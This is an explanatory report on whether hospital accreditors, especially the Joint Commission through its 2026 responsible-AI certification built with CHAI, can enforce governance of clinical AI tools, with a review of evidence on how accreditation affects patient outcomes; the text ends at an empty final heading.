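# Accreditation bodies as a channel for AI governance requirements

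## What accreditation is and what makes organizations comply

Accreditation is a judgment by an outside body, called an accreditor, that a whole organization meets written standards. The organization has to renew it at intervals. Accreditors are usually private. In the United States they inspect hospitals, laboratories, imaging centers and colleges, and the federal government relies on their judgments when deciding who may receive public money. Since 2024 some accreditors have begun to write standards for how these organizations use artificial intelligence (AI).

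Suppose a 90-bed hospital buys software that reads patient records and warns nurses when someone may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The vendor supplies an accuracy figure from its own tests, but the software may work less well on this hospital's patients, and no federal law spells out how the hospital should check. The hospital's accreditor already sends inspectors about every three years to look at infection control, drug storage and staff records. It could add a standard requiring hospitals to test such tools on their own patients before putting them into use.

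The local test matters because a model that works well in one hospital may not work well in another. According to *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, Epic, whose records software runs in more than half of US hospitals, sold a sepsis model that scored 0.63 in outside validation, far below its advertised performance. The score is the chance that the model ranks a patient with sepsis above one without it, so a coin flip would get 0.5. Hospitals now routinely buy AI tools. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 81% of hospitals used AI in 2025, and that 88% of those had tools from a developer other than their records vendor.

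Some law does apply to AI in health care. The Food and Drug Administration oversees some medical software but concentrates its enforcement on tools that act without a physician in the loop, according to Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. By the end of July 2026, 22 states had enacted 33 laws on AI in health care, but there is still no comprehensive federal framework, Tanner (2026) reports in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*. Federal regulation may shrink, because the administration has proposed dropping rules that require developers to test new AI products on actual users, according to AONL's *AHA, clinicians worry about administration plans to relax AI safeguards*.

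Left to themselves, hospitals check their AI unevenly. ONC, the federal office for health information technology, reports that 82% of hospitals with predictive AI (software that produces a forecast or risk score) had evaluated at least some of it for accuracy in 2024, but only 57% had checked all or most of their models for bias. Hospitals reported this themselves, so the true figures may well be lower. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and Palmieri and colleagues expect such hospitals to buy ready-made AI and trust the vendor. They compare AI with doctors. A hospital does not examine each new physician's competence from scratch, because a state licensing agency has already done much of that work, but no such agency exists for AI.

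### Accreditation, certification, licensing and attestation

A license is permission from a government, and operating without one is illegal. Certification is usually voluntary and is a narrower judgment than accreditation, covering one program or one aspect of an organization, such as its management of AI. An attestation is an organization's own statement that it complies, made without an inspection.

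For the hospital with the sepsis software, an attestation would be a signed form saying that staff had tested the tool. A certifier would send someone to examine how the hospital chooses and monitors its AI tools, and would issue a certificate covering only that. An accreditor would judge the entire hospital, with AI as one topic among many. A hospital can lose a certificate without much harm, but losing accreditation can threaten its income.

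These terms are used more loosely in practice, and the American Nurses Association notes that different settings and countries apply them inconsistently. Education also has "programmatic" accreditors, which judge a single course of study rather than the whole institution. CAAHEP's *About Accreditation* describes CAAHEP, which covers health-related training, as one of them. One body may also offer both accreditation and certification. For example, the Joint Commission is the main US hospital accreditor, and most of its certifications are open only to hospitals it already accredits.

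### Who the accreditors are

Only some accreditors are membership bodies that police their own members, though people often describe accreditors in general that way. The commissions that accredit whole colleges fit the description, since their member colleges pay dues and help choose the commissioners who judge them.

Professional societies are a looser fit. The American College of Radiology accredits imaging centers and the College of American Pathologists accredits laboratories, but the members of both are individual doctors, not facilities. The interests of doctors and facilities still overlap considerably, since a radiologist who belongs to the College of Radiology may own or run a center that it inspects.

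The Joint Commission, an independent nonprofit founded in 1951, evaluates more than 23,000 health care organizations and programs (The Joint Commission, 2025). Hospitals pay it for inspections as customers rather than members. They have no vote over its standards but can switch to another accreditor.

In the system built around the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), national accreditation bodies such as ANAB in the United States and UKAS in Britain check the firms that issue certificates. Those firms check everyone else. ANSI's *Difference Between Accreditation and Certification* places accreditation at the top of this system. For AI, ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists two standards, one that sets out how an organization should manage its AI and one that sets requirements for the firms that audit such organizations. When a software company advertises an "accredited" ISO certificate,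 the accreditation belongs to the auditor, and no accreditor has judged the company itself.

### What binds an organization to a standard

Accreditation is voluntary on paper. Several forces make it close to compulsory for some organizations and easy to ignore for others:

- Public money is the strongest. Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, pays only hospitals that meet its conditions, and accreditation is one way to prove it. For colleges, access to more than $100 billion a year in federal student aid depends on a recognized accreditor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s College Accreditation Overhaul Moves a Step Forward* (2026).
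- Payer contracts extend the pressure to private insurers, which also require accreditation before a hospital can bill them, as Palmieri and colleagues note.
- Insurance can work through price, when a liability insurer asks about accreditation or a certificate before it sets a premium.
- Customers can refuse to sign with a software vendor that has no certificate.
- Reputation is the weakest, and it is mainly what supports a voluntary seal such as the Joint Commission's AI certification, which Hughes (2026), in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*, reports that one health system had earned by August 2026.

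The courts add some weight to these. They hold hospitals to a standard of reasonable care, and Palmieri and colleagues argue that guidance from a reputable body helps define what is reasonable. A hospital that ignored its accreditor's advice on AI could have trouble justifying that to a jury, even if the advice was never a requirement.

Hospitals can qualify for public money through deemed status, which is a government's acceptance of private accreditation as proof that an organization meets the government's own conditions. Congress wrote it into Medicare at the start, in 1965. A hospital that wants Medicare payment can have a state agency inspect it or use an accreditor approved by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). According to CMS's *Accrediting Organizations (AOs)*, the agency approves accreditors whose standards meet or exceed Medicare's and whose inspections are comparable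 to the state agencies'. If the hospital passes, the accreditor recommends deemed status and CMS may grant it. Under the regulation, published in the eCFR, the online edition of federal rules, the hospital may still face a validation survey, a second inspection that checks the accreditor's findings. For imaging centers outside hospitals, a 2008 law makes accreditation the only route to Medicare payment for MRI, CT and nuclear scans.

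Accreditors' standards must meet or exceed Medicare's conditions, so an accreditor can add an AI requirement without waiting for Congress. But Medicare payment depends only on the conditions themselves, and a hospital that dislikes the addition can move to another approved accreditor, or to the state agency, and keep billing Medicare. A CMS rule of June 2026 may make it easier to tell which standards go beyond the conditions. According to ASHE, the hospital engineers' society, accreditors will have to match their baseline standards to Medicare's conditions and supply a table showing which corresponds to which. An AI standard with no matching condition in that table would clearly be optional for Medicare purposes.

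Lee Fleisher of the University of Pennsylvania and Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos of Duke argue that Medicare's minimum conditions already require hospitals to have policies on AI, including the qualifications of its users and the monitoring of safety problems (Fierce Healthcare, *CMS, HHS can use existing federal authority to regulate AI safety*). On their reading, CMS and the accreditors could investigate AI failures today, and a hospital could not avoid the requirements by switching accreditor. Whether CMS tells its inspectors to apply this reading matters more than whether it is legally correct. General language about safety does not specify what counts as an adequate test of a sepsis model.

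### From a written standard to a better outcome

Binding an organization to a standard is one step in a longer process. An accreditor writes the standard, organizations become bound by it, an inspection (called a survey) checks compliance, the organizations correct the problems the surveyors find, daily practice changes, and outcomes improve. The process can fail at any step, as the sepsis software illustrates.

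The standard may be too vague to enforce. If it requires testing "where appropriate", the hospital decides what is appropriate. Or it may require more than a 90-bed hospital can do, and the accreditor then has to choose between failing a large share of its customers and not enforcing the standard. The review *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* concludes that most hospitals lack the infrastructure and trained staff that AI governance needs, so this problem is likely. The standard also doesn't bind a hospital that can switch to an accreditor without it.

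How thoroughly a survey checks a hospital's use of AI depends on the method. Surveyors can read the hospital's AI policy and mark the requirement as met. They can also run a tracer, which follows one patient or one tool through every document and person involved, to learn, for example, who approved the sepsis software, what the test on local patients showed, and whether the night nurse knows what the alarm means. A tracer is slower and requires a surveyor who can tell a sound validation report from a poor one. Ordinary surveys have problems too. CMS (2026), whose approved accreditors survey more than 9,000 providers a year, complained that some were telling facilities the survey date in advance, against its policy. The June 2026 rule responds in part by having state agencies accompany and observe accreditors.

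The hospital then files a correction plan, and the accreditor checks that it carried the plan out. As a last resort, the accreditor can withdraw accreditation, but this would do such damage to the hospital and the town that depends on it that accreditors have good reason to hesitate. CMS found providers that still held their accreditation after Medicare had expelled them over quality and safety.

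Even if all of this works and the hospital tests and retunes its software, nurses may still dismiss the alarm because it goes off too often. If they do heed it, patients may fare no better, perhaps because doctors had already spotted most of the cases. The effect on patients is the link that matters most and the hardest to study, and evidence about earlier links can't establish it. For example, ONC found that 66% of hospitals with predictive AI had a committee or task force responsible for evaluating it, but that finding is not evidence of how good the evaluations were.

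### Capture, box-ticking and accreditor shopping

Three kinds of failure are common. One is capture, in which an overseer serves the interests of those it oversees, perhaps because they pay or govern it. For example, an accreditor might draft a strict rule on testing AI, send it to a panel of hospital executives for comment, and then publish a version that accepts the vendor's own test results. This can happen without bribery, and the panel may sincerely have thought the first draft impractical.

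Accreditors can also have financial conflicts of interest. CMS objected that they were selling consulting to the facilities they accredit, often just before a survey, and its new rule limits the practice. Accreditors may not run mock surveys for a provider before its initial survey or within 12 months of re-accreditation, according to RISE's *CMS tightens oversight of accrediting organizations*. In education, draft federal rules would bar college accreditors from sharing staff, equipment or offices with affiliated trade associations. The Council for Higher Education Accreditation (CHEA, 2026) links this proposal to worries about the associations' influence over standards and about unnecessary costs. *AMA, AAMC up in arms over new accreditation rule* (Brady, 2026) reports that the Education Department finalized its overhaul in October 2026 and that groups representing doctors and medical schools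 are preparing to fight it in court.

Box-ticking, which researchers call decoupling, means producing the documents a standard requires without changing daily practice. For example, a hospital's AI committee might meet every quarter and file minutes that never mention that a ward has muted its sepsis alarm. Standards that require structures such as committees encourage this, because structures are easy to show to a surveyor. Medicare's hospital conditions from 1965 to 1986 largely measured staff qualifications, written policies and committee structure, according to a passage that the American Hospital Association quotes in *AHA Submits Comments on CMS Proposed Rule*. Much current advice on AI also begins with a committee and a written policy. Both are reasonable, but a hospital can have them and still not know whether its software works.

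Accreditor shopping means moving, or threatening to move, to a more lenient accreditor. For example, a chain of twelve hospitals that fails a new AI standard might tell its accreditor that a competing accreditor has no such standard. To avoid losing twelve fees at once, the accreditor might then postpone the standard for a year. The chain would get the delay without switching, and the public record would show no trace of the threat.

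Regulators disagree about how much to fear that organizations will seek out lenient accreditors. Draft rules that the U.S. Department of Education (2026) circulated in April treat avoiding or delaying oversight as an illegitimate reason for a college to change accreditor. NECHE (2026), the New England college commission, describes a similar test in the August proposal for colleges that want more than one accreditor. The government would accept a college's explanation unless the real purpose was something like evading enforcement. This test depends heavily on motive, and few colleges will put in writing that they want a more lenient accreditor. The department also announced nearly $15 million in grants for new accreditors and for efforts to help colleges gain accreditation or switch accreditors, because it sees competition as a remedy for costly and complacent oversight.

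Competition among accreditors may help where they compete on price or on the quality of their inspections, but it works badly for a new and expensive requirement. An accreditor that makes hospitals test their AI raises its customers' costs while its rivals do not. It will find the standard hard to keep unless its rivals adopt it too or Medicare adds it to its minimum requirements.

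## The Joint Commission's AI certification for hospitals

The Joint Commission has avoided that problem so far by making its AI standards optional. Its Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare certification, which launched on June 1, 2026, is separate from the accreditation that hospitals use to qualify for Medicare. Hospitals that want the certification apply and pay for a review, but they don't need it to keep their accreditation. Few hospitals may apply in the early years, but the program still matters because the main US hospital accreditor now has AI standards and a way to check whether hospitals meet them, and it could later make some of them compulsory.

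### From a partnership to a certification

In June 2025 the Joint Commission announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit founded by clinicians to develop shared practices for AI in health care. CHAI has about 3,000 member organizations, from academic medical centers and rural health systems to startups and large technology companies. The Joint Commission contributed its standard-setting experience and reach among hospitals, and CHAI contributed practices its members had already agreed on. The partners expected to be the first to issue AI guidance for more than 80% of US health care organizations and programs, a figure that describes how many the guidance could reach and does not estimate how many would follow it.

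The first product was *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, guidance that the Joint Commission and CHAI published in September 2025. To prepare it, the Joint Commission met with groups from across the industry, surveyed its accredited hospitals about what they would find useful, and reviewed existing frameworks, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the federal standards institute. The guidance is deliberately general. It covers how hospitals deploy and use AI, but not how developers should build it or whether any particular tool works.

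CHAI then turned the guidance into a set of more practical playbooks and published them on May 27, 2026. More than 150 people took part in the workshops and working groups, according to CHAI (2026). The certification opened five days later, which left hospitals almost no time to build a program around the playbooks before applying, so the first applicants were likely to be health systems that already had a program.

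### What the guidance asks hospitals to do

The guidance defines health AI broadly. It includes software that helps diagnose patients, but also software that schedules appointments, drafts clinical notes or handles billing. It then sets out seven elements of responsible use:

- AI policies and governance. The hospital writes policies for choosing and using AI, makes a formal group responsible for oversight, and names someone with technical expertise to lead the work. An existing committee can do the job. The hospital's board should receive regular updates on AI use and its results.
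- Patient privacy and transparency. The hospital protects patient data and explains to staff and patients how it uses AI. It should notify patients "when appropriate" if AI directly affects their care.
- Data security and data use. The hospital encrypts patient data, restricts access and plans for breaches. Its contracts should limit what a vendor may do with exported data, forbid the vendor from re-identifying patients, and let the hospital audit the vendor.
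- Ongoing quality monitoring. Before buying a tool, the hospital asks how the vendor tested it and whether the vendor will tune or validate it on patients like the hospital's own. Once the tool is in use, the hospital keeps checking it, and does so more often if it informs clinical decisions.
- Voluntary, blinded reporting of safety events. The hospital reports AI errors and near misses to an independent organization, which shares the lessons with other hospitals without revealing where the events happened.
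- Risk and bias assessment. The hospital records each tool's known risks and checks whether the developer's data and tests represent the patients it serves, both before and during use.
- Education and training. Staff learn how to use each tool they work with, what its limits are, and where to find the hospital's AI policies.

For the 90-bed hospital with the sepsis software, the elements on monitoring and bias matter most, but the guidance sets no minimum accuracy, number of patients for a local test or interval between checks. The hospital might run the software for three months with its alarms hidden from nurses and check its predictions against which patients developed sepsis. It might instead email the vendor a few questions and file the answers. The first approach is far better, but the hospital could plausibly describe either as following the guidance, especially since it calls for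 bias checks only "when possible".

The hospital may also get its monitoring from the vendor, for example through a dashboard that comes with the software. This makes sense for a hospital with no data scientists, but it means the vendor measures the performance of its own product. This is a practical concern, since outside validation revealed the Epic sepsis model's poor score.

### What the playbooks add

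The playbooks are more specific about what to do first. They cover eight domains: AI policy, organizational structures, resources, managing tools from purchase to retirement, risk assessment, data management, outside vendors, and staff training. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a presentation for health centers in New York, lists starting steps for each domain. A health center would begin by listing the AI tools it uses and choosing someone to own the AI policy. It would then write a checklist for approving new tools, set up alerts for drops in performance, decide in advance when to stop using a tool, and review its vendors every year.

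The most concrete part is a tool for rating risk. The user rates the software as low, medium or high risk on eleven questions about danger to patients and eight about data and technology. One question is how close the software is to the patient. Back-office software rates low, a scheduling chatbot rates medium, and anything a clinician uses to make a judgment about a patient rates high. Another question is whether a person reviews the output. The rating is low if an expert always reviews it before anyone acts, and high if nobody does. A third is how much the hospital knows about the data behind the model.

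The sepsis software would rate high for closeness to the patient. It would also rate high on data if the vendor disclosed nothing about how it trained the model. It would rate low on human review because a nurse or doctor looks at each alarm before treating anyone, but that rating assumes the review happens. If the night shift has muted the alarm, or if doctors order antibiotics every time it sounds, the rating is wrong. The mistake would not appear in the hospital's paperwork, so someone has to ask the staff.

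### What the certification covers

The certification groups its standards into five areas: governance; data management; reducing risk and bias; monitoring and validating safety and effectiveness; and transparency, education and training. Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) gives examples of what reviewers may look for, including written policies on permitted and prohibited uses of AI, a plan for addressing risks and biases, and support for patient consent and education.

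The program is voluntary, and it evaluates a hospital's process for choosing and monitoring AI tools rather than the tools themselves. A certified hospital may therefore still use a poor sepsis model, although a sound process should in principle eventually expose it. A vendor whose software is used at a certified hospital can't claim that the Joint Commission has approved it.

Hospitals that the Joint Commission doesn't accredit can also apply for its AI certification, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. The original plan was narrower. Healthcare Innovation's *Joint Commission, CHAI Publish Guidance on AI Development* described a certification for the more than 22,000 organizations that the Joint Commission already accredits or certifies. The change lets a hospital with a competing accreditor earn the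 certificate without switching, and it makes the program look more like a product for sale and less like a part of accreditation.

### What happened to the reporting of AI errors

Six of the guidance's seven elements clearly carry over into the certification's five areas. The exception, confidential reporting of safety events to an outside body, has no area of its own. Hackensack Meridian Health, the first health system to earn the certification, also does not list it among the areas the Joint Commission evaluated. The detailed standards on monitoring might still include some form of reporting. The playbooks call for an incident reporting process, but the starting steps describe one inside the organization.

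The guidance pointed hospitals to several existing reporting channels, including Patient Safety Organizations (federally listed groups that collect confidential reports) and, for tools that are regulated medical devices, the Food and Drug Administration. It also cited CHAI's planned Health AI Registry as an example of voluntary reporting. By July 2026, CHAI was presenting the registry as a place to find model cards, standardized descriptions of AI tools that vendors can submit. These cards describe how a tool should perform, so they do not replace reports of what went wrong in hospitals.

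The closest thing to the original idea came from outside the partnership in August 2026, when ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, expanded its confidential Problem Reporting Network to cover errors, malfunctions and near misses involving clinical AI (Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*). ECRI also surveyed 124 hospital leaders in quality, safety, risk and compliance. Over the previous year, 31% had come across an AI output that they believed was incorrect or misleading, and 9% confirmed that an AI error had reached a patient or influenced a decision about care. Another 35% were unsure whether errors had occurred. The sample is small, so these percentages are rough. The 35% is probably the most important figure, because these leaders are responsible for knowing about such errors.

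Without shared reports, each hospital has to discover a tool's problems by itself. If an update made the sepsis software miss cases among dialysis patients, a 90-bed hospital might see two misses in a year and put them down to chance, while a body collecting reports from 200 hospitals would see a pattern within weeks. ECRI's network could collect these reports, but reporting is voluntary and a hospital gains little from it. The Joint Commission could give hospitals a reason to report by making outside reporting a condition of certification.

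### One tool from start to finish

Hackensack Meridian, a New Jersey health system with 18 hospitals, had earned the certification by August 2026. Joel Klein, its chief digital and information officer, said in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026) that the Joint Commission used the same method for the review as for a hospital survey and relied heavily on tracers.

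The reviewer picked one tool from the health system's AI inventory and asked to see everything associated with it. This is better than letting the hospital choose its own example, but the reviewer can pick only tools that are listed. AI now arrives inside software that hospitals bought for other reasons, and if an update switched on a tool without anyone noticing, the inventory wouldn't include it. Klein acknowledged that health systems are acquiring AI tools so fast that keeping track of them is increasingly difficult.

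The reviewer then examined a vendor contract, choosing a long, complicated and extensively negotiated one with a major corporate partner. Under the guidance, such a contract should cover the vendor's use of patient data and the hospital's right to audit, and the parties should have discussed who monitors the tool. Klein thought it was a good choice because it showed how the health system handles a complex partnership. But it was probably also among the contracts that lawyers had reviewed most closely. The contract for a cheap tool that a single department bought on standard terms might have been a harder test.

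The reviewer then asked for the data the health system had used to evaluate the tool, how it had put the tool into use, and how it had rated the risks. These requests go well beyond reading a policy. If the 90-bed hospital had only a vendor's brochure to show for its sepsis software, the gap would be obvious. It's less clear what happens when a hospital does have evaluation data, because Klein didn't describe what result would have counted as a failure or whether the reviewer had the statistical training to spot a weak study.

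Finally, the reviewer asked people involved with the tool, including its users, in detail whether and how they used it. Klein said the aim is to learn whether staff follow the tool slavishly, whether they even know it exists, and whether it helps or hinders their work. An emergency room nurse told the team that the tool's output was one more data point to weigh alongside results such as a patient's white blood cell count. This answer was reassuring, but the nurse knew that a reviewer was asking, and one interview is little evidence of practice across 18 hospitals.

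Interviews are the part of the tracer most likely to catch box-ticking. Minutes, contracts and risk ratings all come from the office that runs the AI program, but a night nurse who has never heard of the tool can contradict them. The method's value depends on how many tools the reviewer traces and how many people they interview. Klein, an executive with an obvious interest in the certificate's reputation, gives no numbers for either.

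### Which hospitals apply

Hackensack Meridian completed the certification process in only three weeks, Healthcare Dive reports, but the health system had been using its own AI governance framework for four years. The review therefore mostly confirmed existing work. That helps patients and business partners identify hospitals that manage AI well, but it isn't evidence that the certification changed anything.

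No other organization appears to have announced earning the certification by early December 2026, six months after the launch. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, told Healthcare Dive in August that many of its member health systems were preparing to apply. It's too early to call the program a failure, since hospitals need time to prepare and some may be under review. One would also expect a slow start for a certificate that brings no extra Medicare payment and whose cost depends on the organization's type and size.

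The hospitals that most need the standards are probably the least likely to apply for certification. In ONC's survey, more than two in five hospitals with predictive AI had not checked most of their models for bias. Such a hospital would have to do a lot of work to pass a serious review, and it can avoid the embarrassment of failing by not applying.

Other figures suggest that formal structures have spread faster than knowledge of them. ONC found that two-thirds of hospitals with predictive AI have a committee or task force to evaluate it, but only 27% of clinicians say they know how their organizations are handling AI governance, according to a Wolters Kluwer report cited by Healthcare Dive. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so they can't be compared closely. CHAI's slides state, without a source, that fewer than 30% of health systems have a formal AI governance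 framework. ONC's figure suggests that the true share is higher, unless "formal framework" means much more than a committee.

None of these surveys measured how good the evaluations were. The Joint Commission could help fill this gap by publishing, without naming hospitals, what its certification reviewers find when they ask for evaluation data.

### The dispute over CHAI

The playbooks provide the framework for the certification, so it matters who influenced them. CHAI's backers include Microsoft, OpenAI, the Mayo Clinic and Duke Health. In October 2025, senior officials at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publicly attacked the coalition. Deputy Secretary Jim O'Neill told Politico that CHAI could become a "cartel" and that nobody should feel compelled to submit their work for analysis by competitors (Gizmodo, *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*).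 In an op-ed, O'Neill and Marty Makary, the commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration, wrote that HHS would not let CHAI act as an "implicitly government-backed regulator". Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. then posted a warning about a "regulatory cartel" (Becker's Hospital Review, *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation*).

Anderson replied that CHAI's 3,000 members include startups and smaller providers (KFF Health News, *HHS Declares Coalition For Health AI Won't Squeeze Out The Startups*, 2025). CHAI also defended its work on safety and transparency standards and said it wanted to work with HHS (Gamble, *CHAI Addresses Criticism Over Standards, Aims to Work With HHS Leaders*, 2025).

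The officials were mainly objecting to a different CHAI project, an effort to have private bodies vet AI products. If a startup needed approval from a laboratory that its larger competitors helped to run, the competitors could delay it or learn its secrets. The hospital certification doesn't approve products, so it doesn't give competitors this power. It may still put some indirect pressure on startups. The guidance recommends CHAI's model card as a way to collect information from vendors, and CHAI encourages health centers to ask vendors to submit cards to its registry. But filling in a form is a much smaller burden than handing a product to rivals for testing, and hospitals have good reason to want the information.

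A better worry about the certification is that large health systems and vendors shape what counts as responsible use by hospitals. Anderson's membership figure is weak evidence against this, since a member that pays dues and attends a webinar has far less influence than one that sends staff to every working group. CHAI says that more than 100 health care organizations, including community health centers, collaborated on the playbooks, which is better evidence of breadth. It also published the playbooks for anyone to use. But large systems can spare more people for this kind of work, so the results very likely resemble what they already do. A system with 18 hospitals can easily support a policy owner, a cross-functional committee and a formal intake process for new tools, while a hospital with 90 beds might need the same three people to fill every role.

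The guidance contains some hints of the industry's interests. It argues that voluntary reporting will reduce the potential for "stifling regulatory burden", though hospitals may well report more errors when they don't fear punishment, which would have been a sufficient reason. It also suggests that hospitals consider products from both partners, including CHAI's model card and the Joint Commission's framework for responsible use of health data, which has its own voluntary certification. In December 2024, Inova, a Virginia health system, became the first to earn that certification, according to the Joint Commission's *Inova First in Nation to Achieve Responsible Use of Health Data Certification* (2024). CHAI also expects a group of partner companies that sell governance software to match their products to the playbooks' controls, which gives those companies a stake in how many controls there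 are.

None of this proves capture. The playbooks don't obviously favor one vendor, and they would probably be less practical if hospitals had no part in writing them. The wording may be soft because the partners wanted something that hospitals of every size could adopt. Still, most of the people who wrote the standards work for organizations that will have to meet them, or that sell to those organizations. Patient groups also belong to CHAI, but that doesn't mean they changed the text.

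The officials' op-ed also called for fewer federal barriers to AI, and it didn't propose that the government write hospital standards in CHAI's place. O'Neill later softened the criticism somewhat in Fierce Healthcare's *Deputy Secretary O’Neill talks radical transformation of government and AI*, accepting that private companies have a right to team up and say what they like but objecting to the impression that CHAI was the regulator or the only way to reach the department. On that view, a voluntary certificate is unobjectionable, but an AI standard inside ordinary accreditation would be harder to accept, because the government relies on accreditation to decide which hospitals Medicare pays.

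### Whether to make the standards compulsory

The best argument for moving the AI standards into ordinary accreditation is that they would then reach hospitals that would never volunteer for certification. The Joint Commission already inspects those hospitals using tracers, in which a surveyor follows a patient's care through the hospital. A surveyor tracing a sepsis patient's care could also ask who approved the sepsis software and how the hospital tested it.

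Compulsory standards would also give small hospitals more bargaining power with vendors. CHAI's slides list limited negotiating power among the problems of community health centers, and a 90-bed hospital is in much the same position. A vendor can refuse a single hospital that asks for validation on its own patients, but it has a commercial reason to produce that kind of evidence routinely if several thousand hospitals need it for their next survey. Compulsory standards could create that demand, which a voluntary certificate with one holder can't, and the cost per hospital would fall.

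The Joint Commission, however, aims to reduce the burden of accreditation through its Accreditation 360 program, which took effect for hospitals in January 2026. Its November 2025 newsletter describes fewer required performance measures, now focused on maternal health, patient safety and psychiatric care (Joint Commission, 2025). Hospitals can choose extra check-ins between surveys, but the Joint Commission doesn't intend these to monitor compliance. Hospitals seeking its cardiac and stroke certifications can choose a review by video instead of a visit. The new requirements that its surveyors began to apply in March 2026 follow fire codes and Medicare's conditions, and a rule on testing AI doesn't fit naturally in either. Adding a chapter on AI would increase the burden on hospitals just after the Joint Commission promised to reduce it.

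Competition is a further obstacle, because a hospital that disliked the AI chapter could switch to another approved accreditor. Other accreditors are entering the field, but not necessarily with the same customers. *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations* (Pennic, 2026) reports that URAC awarded its first health care AI accreditations to three companies. A program for companies does not stop a hospital from choosing an accreditor that has no AI requirements.

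Adding AI requirements to accreditation could create political problems worse than the economic ones. The Joint Commission needs approval from CMS, which is part of HHS, to give hospitals a route to Medicare payment. If it built CHAI's playbooks into the standards covered by that approval, it would come close to creating the government-backed private regulator that HHS leaders promised to prevent. It might avoid this problem by writing its own requirements without reference to CHAI, but they would resemble the playbooks.

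There are also reasons to wait before making the standards compulsory, apart from pressure from hospitals or officials. The playbooks are only a few months old, and CHAI's risk rating tool is already in its third version. Surveyors would need training before they could judge a validation study. Joint Commission leaders told Olsen (2026) in *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* that they designed the certification to work for everyone from major health systems to small rural clinics, but the only known holder so far is a major health system. Requiring certification before any small hospital has passed would be risky. It's also unclear how much hospital accreditation improves care.

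These objections are weaker against a small part of the standards than against the whole set. The Joint Commission could require every hospital to keep an inventory of its AI tools and, for any tool that informs treatment, to show surveyors test results from its own patients. These two requirements would be easier to reconcile with Accreditation 360 than all five areas of the standards, and a surveyor could check them in about an hour. Small hospitals would struggle with the testing requirement unless they could share the work with neighboring hospitals or rely on results from similar ones.

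Even this modest version would be safer for the Joint Commission with Medicare's support. If CMS adopted Fleisher and Economou-Zavlanos's reading of its existing conditions, every approved accreditor would have to check hospitals' use of AI. Otherwise the Joint Commission would be acting alone, at some risk to its business and its standing with the department. For now, the 90-bed hospital can install its sepsis software, skip the certification, and pass its next survey without anyone checking whether the alarm works.

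## What hospital accreditation has been shown to change

The case for putting AI standards into ordinary accreditation depends on accreditation changing what happens to patients. The Joint Commission's AI certification is too new to test this, but researchers have studied hospital accreditation for more than two decades. They have found that hospitals follow more of the accreditor's standards as they prepare for a survey. The evidence that patients fare better is much weaker, and the average effect on deaths is probably small.

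### Accreditors compared with state inspectors

US hospitals can qualify for Medicare through either an accreditor or a state agency, so researchers can compare the two groups. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies inspected. The study used Medicare records of about 4.2 million admissions in 2014 for 15 common medical conditions, including pneumonia and sepsis, and six common operations. It adjusted for patients' age, sex, poverty and other illnesses, and for hospital characteristics such as size and rural location, and it compared hospitals only with others in the same region.

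The table gives their results, with the differences converted to cases per 10,000 admissions. The brackets contain the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data.

| Outcome within 30 days | Accredited | State-inspected | Accredited hospitals, per 10,000 admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% | 40 fewer (10 to 80 fewer) |
| Deaths, operations | 2.4% | 2.4% | No difference (30 fewer to 30 more) |
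| Readmissions, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% | 80 fewer (40 to 130 fewer) |
| Readmissions, operations | 15.9% | 15.6% | 30 more (120 fewer to 160 more) |

If accreditation caused the difference in medical deaths, a small hospital with 500 medical admissions a year would have about two fewer deaths a year. Its staff could not distinguish that from chance, but the reduction across the country would be well worthwhile.

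The researchers did not count this difference as statistically significant because its P value was 0.03 and they required one below 0.0125. They set that stricter threshold because they were making four main comparisons, which raises the odds that one appears significant by chance. By a rough calculation, a confidence interval widened to match the threshold would run from about 80 fewer deaths to a few more. The paper concludes that accreditation "is not associated with lower mortality", which is a little too strong, because the results rule out a large benefit but not a modest one.

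It's also hard to know what caused the difference, because the two groups of hospitals are unlike each other. Of the state-inspected hospitals, 93% had fewer than 100 beds, compared with 36% of the accredited ones, and only 28% had an intensive care unit, compared with 71%. Statistical adjustment can't fully correct for gaps that wide. Lam and colleagues expected the remaining bias to favor accreditation, since hospitals with more money are more likely to buy it. But the bias could favor state inspection if larger hospitals receive sicker patients and billing records don't show how sick they are.

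The study also can't show whether inspection is better than no inspection, because inspectors visited both groups. It shows that private accreditors add little, as measured by deaths and readmissions, to what a state agency does with the same Medicare conditions. That comparison is more useful for AI than one with uninspected hospitals, because an accreditor's AI standard would also add to Medicare's conditions.

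Patients rated the accredited hospitals slightly lower, at 3.2 stars out of five against 3.4. Only about 30% of patients returned the questionnaire, so the difference may reflect who replied more than the quality of care.

Lam and colleagues also found no consistent difference between hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission and those accredited by other bodies. Death rates for medical conditions were 10.1% and 10.3%, and readmission rates were identical. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (2026) compared the Joint Commission with DNV, a newer rival that inspects hospitals every year. Of 24 outcomes, only deaths from heart failure differed significantly, in the Joint Commission's favor. With 24 tests, one would expect about one such result by chance.

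These findings are mildly reassuring about accreditor shopping, since hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission's rivals don't appear to be more dangerous. They also weaken the case that the Joint Commission's own standards, as distinct from Medicare's, have done much for patients.

### Studies that favor accreditation

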